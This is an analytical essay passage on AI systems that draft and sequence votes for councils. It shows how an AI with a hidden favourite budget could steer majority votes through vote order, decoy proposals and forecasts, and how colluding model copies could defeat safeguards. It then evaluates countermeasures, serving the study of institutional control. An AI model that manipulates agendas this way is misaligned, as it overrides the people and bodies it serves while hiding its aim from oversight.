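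Drawing the voting order at random after submissions close makes it harder to tailor proposals to the order. But if short-sighted members vote on (38,38), (38,−36) and (80,0) in random order, the AI still has a one in six chance of getting its favourite. That is too high, because the council could reduce the chance to zero by putting the default last. If the council publishes the order before the first vote, members can still look ahead.

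### A cap on revisions

Limiting the number of proposals helps less predictably than it seems to, because the right limit depends on how members vote.

| Proposals the AI may make | Short-sighted members | Members who look ahead, with real-time control |
|---|---|---|
| One | (28,0) | (28,0) |
| Two | (65,11) | (53,20) |
| Three | (80,0) | (57,0) |
| No limit | (80,0) | about (28,0) |

If members look ahead, a cap of three proposals is worse than no cap, because the AI gains from a known last round. If members are short-sighted, unlimited reopening gives the AI everything. Only a cap of one proposal is safe in both cases, but the council then faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer that nobody can improve. The cap must also apply to the subject as a whole, because otherwise the AI can divide its proposals among several bills.

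A rule about which votes are final can also help, though it is hard to design. In the four-policy example from Ali and colleagues, the setter normally moves the group from z to y, then to x, and then to its favourite, w. If passing w, y or z ended the voting and only x could serve as an interim step, the setter would get y however many rounds it had. To write such a rule, a council would have to know beforehand which proposals could serve as interim steps.

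Adding a ban on reopening settled questions to a cap may not spread the benefits widely. Bernheim and colleagues summarise a companion study in which nobody could reconsider a local project once it had passed. The results never benefited more than a bare majority. When passing a project also took a supermajority, only a minority benefited, and that minority shrank as the required majority grew.

### Separating the drafter from the sequencer

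An AI that only drafts proposals cannot get (80,0) past a clerk who puts the default last. An AI that only sequences votes is limited to what others submit, but it can still have a lot of influence. Suppose members submit (20,0), (40,20) and (0,40). The AI can call a vote on (0,40), which fails, then (20,0), which passes, and then (40,20), which also passes. That result is 45 from the AI's favourite, closer than it could get with both powers and a final vote. Since (40,20) would lose a final vote, separating the two powers works best together with one.

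Separating drafting from sequencing requires a second system or a human clerk, and it slows work when the sequencer has to ask what a draft means. The separation fails if both systems have the same aim. Two copies of one model with the same hidden instruction could follow the same majority path without communicating, since each can calculate what the other will do. The sequencer should therefore apply a mechanical rule and be run by a different operator.

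### Withholding vote forecasts

Without good forecasts, an AI can't tell which decoys will work. The five-option list above relied on C's favourite being closer to (60,9) than to (20,−17), by a margin of less than 1. If C wanted a transport cut of 3 thousand, (20,−17) would beat everything on the list, and the outcome would be 62 from the AI's favourite, barely closer than the default. Because members rank the proposals only once, the AI could not learn from the mistake and try again. A ranked vote and a ban on forecasts therefore each make the other more effective.

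The ban may make drafts worse. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project called Generative Social Choice, which collects people's statements and opinions and has GPT-4 write new statements that it predicts will win more support. GPT-4 also predicts how the participants would judge any statement. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Most of that benefit would disappear if the drafter knew nothing about the people it was drafting for. But this design has the same system write the list and make the forecasts.

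A reasonable compromise is to let the drafter see what members say they want and to give the sequencer no information about the members. The sequencer could still learn something from past votes, because each recorded vote between two budgets shows which one is nearer to each member's ideal point, and so which side of a line that point is on. A secret ballot would reveal only totals, but the public could no longer see how its representatives voted.

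### Whether a fair process settles the result

These rules limit an AI that has a favourite policy. One could instead build an AI that has no favourite policy and aims for a fair process, since people who disagree about values may still agree on a fair way to decide. In a related approach, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a function that turns people's preferences into a decision, and proposes judging it by the standards that social choice theory applies to voting rules.

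The voting theorems raise a difficulty for this approach:

1. If a stable winner exists and is on the list, short-sighted members reach it in any order, so the process settles the result.
2. If there is none, different processes can lead to different results, even when each seems fair and a majority supports every step. One pair of questions gave the council (0,0) and another gave it (30,30).
3. Running a process means choosing the questions, the order, the list or the tie-break.
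4. An AI that makes those choices therefore selects the result, even if it has no favourite.

An instruction to be fair does not specify which pair of questions the AI should ask. If it picks the pair that is simplest to explain, ease of explanation determines whether the vote produces A's favourite budget or an equal split for B and C.

The choice of questions makes little difference in a body with a small yolk, but in the example council the two results are 42 apart.

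Almost all public elections have a stable winner, but budgets and policy packages that an AI drafts are much less likely to have one.

Even when there is a stable winner, a group can try to influence policy by changing what a committee learns first. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) study a committee that chooses a policy in each period and learns from the result. Suppose it would choose policy 2 in the first year and policy 1 in the next two. An interest group that favours policy 1 could get it adopted a year early. But the committee would then learn about policy 1 before policy 2, and might switch to a third policy for both remaining years, leaving the group with one year of policy 1 instead of two.

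If there is always a stable winner, whatever the committee learns, the push cannot backfire. Trying policy 1 changes members' opinions of that policy alone, so policy 2 still beats every other untried policy, and the committee chooses policy 1 or policy 2 in the second year. If it chooses policy 1, the group has had two years of its policy, as many as it would have had without the push. If it chooses policy 2, it has tried both and returns to policy 1 in the third year, as it would have done anyway. Anesi and Yu prove that this holds generally for such committees. The conditions that protect a body from agenda control therefore make one successful push worthwhile for any group able to make one. Their result does not show that such a push is easy, but it is a reason to check the AI's briefings even when its agendas are harmless.

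A second reply is to use rules that always choose from the uncovered set. These rules exclude (80,0), because the default covers it. But they still allow both (0,0) and (30,30), which are uncovered because any policy that beats one of them loses to some third policy that does not beat that one. This reply is much stronger in a large body with a small yolk, because the uncovered set is then small.

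A lottery could replace the AI in making the remaining choice, provided that someone other than the AI decides which pairs of questions to include. An even draw between the two pairs gives (0,0) and (30,30) equal chances, but there are infinitely many other pairs, and adding more that favour transport would shift the odds towards it. The lottery's fairness depends on which pairs are listed, so the list needs the same protection as a ranked ballot.

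The last reply, that human chairs hold the same power, is true, and the flying club's fleet is evidence that people use it. So the argument gives no general reason to prefer a human chair, but it does undercut the idea that an AI could be a neutral chair simply by having no opinions.

### What differs when the chair is an AI

Software can recalculate an agenda whenever somebody submits another proposal, even when there are too many proposals for a person to plan around. The method from Bredereck and colleagues for finding a winning order takes on the order of n × m² + m³ steps for n members and m proposals. For 35 members and 100 proposals that is about 1.35 million steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Members would need the same tool to check the agenda before they vote.

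An AI may also know more about voters than a human agenda setter does. A committee chair may understand ten colleagues better than any model does, but cannot predict how thousands of residents would vote on proposals that nobody has written yet. The AI's advantage grows with the size of the body, which partly offsets the protection that large bodies get from a small yolk.

The third difference is that one system can serve many bodies. In a hundred councils like the example, if half the clerks ask about transport and parks and half about the total and the difference, fifty councils add 60 thousand each, or 3 million altogether. If all hundred use one AI with one template, they add either nothing or 6 million, because clerks' differing habits partly cancel out while a shared template repeats its bias in every council. On the other hand, one audit of the template covers all hundred councils,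 and an auditor can rerun the template on past cases, which no human chair would allow.

Lazar and Manuali would avoid the problem by keeping language models "well clear" of formal decisions. They think people with conflicting interests need procedures that are fair and transparent in themselves, and models can do more good by helping citizens stay informed and hold leaders to account. This is the safest approach for a small council, which can write its own agenda. A body with thousands of amendments can still use software such as the Senate's, which applies a rule the members chose.

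Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to decide questions about the process, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. But majorities can cycle over procedures as they do over budgets, so the council may need an agenda setter of its own. It helps to settle the procedure before anyone knows which proposals will come up, because A, B and C would then choose between pairs of questions without knowing whom each pair will favour.
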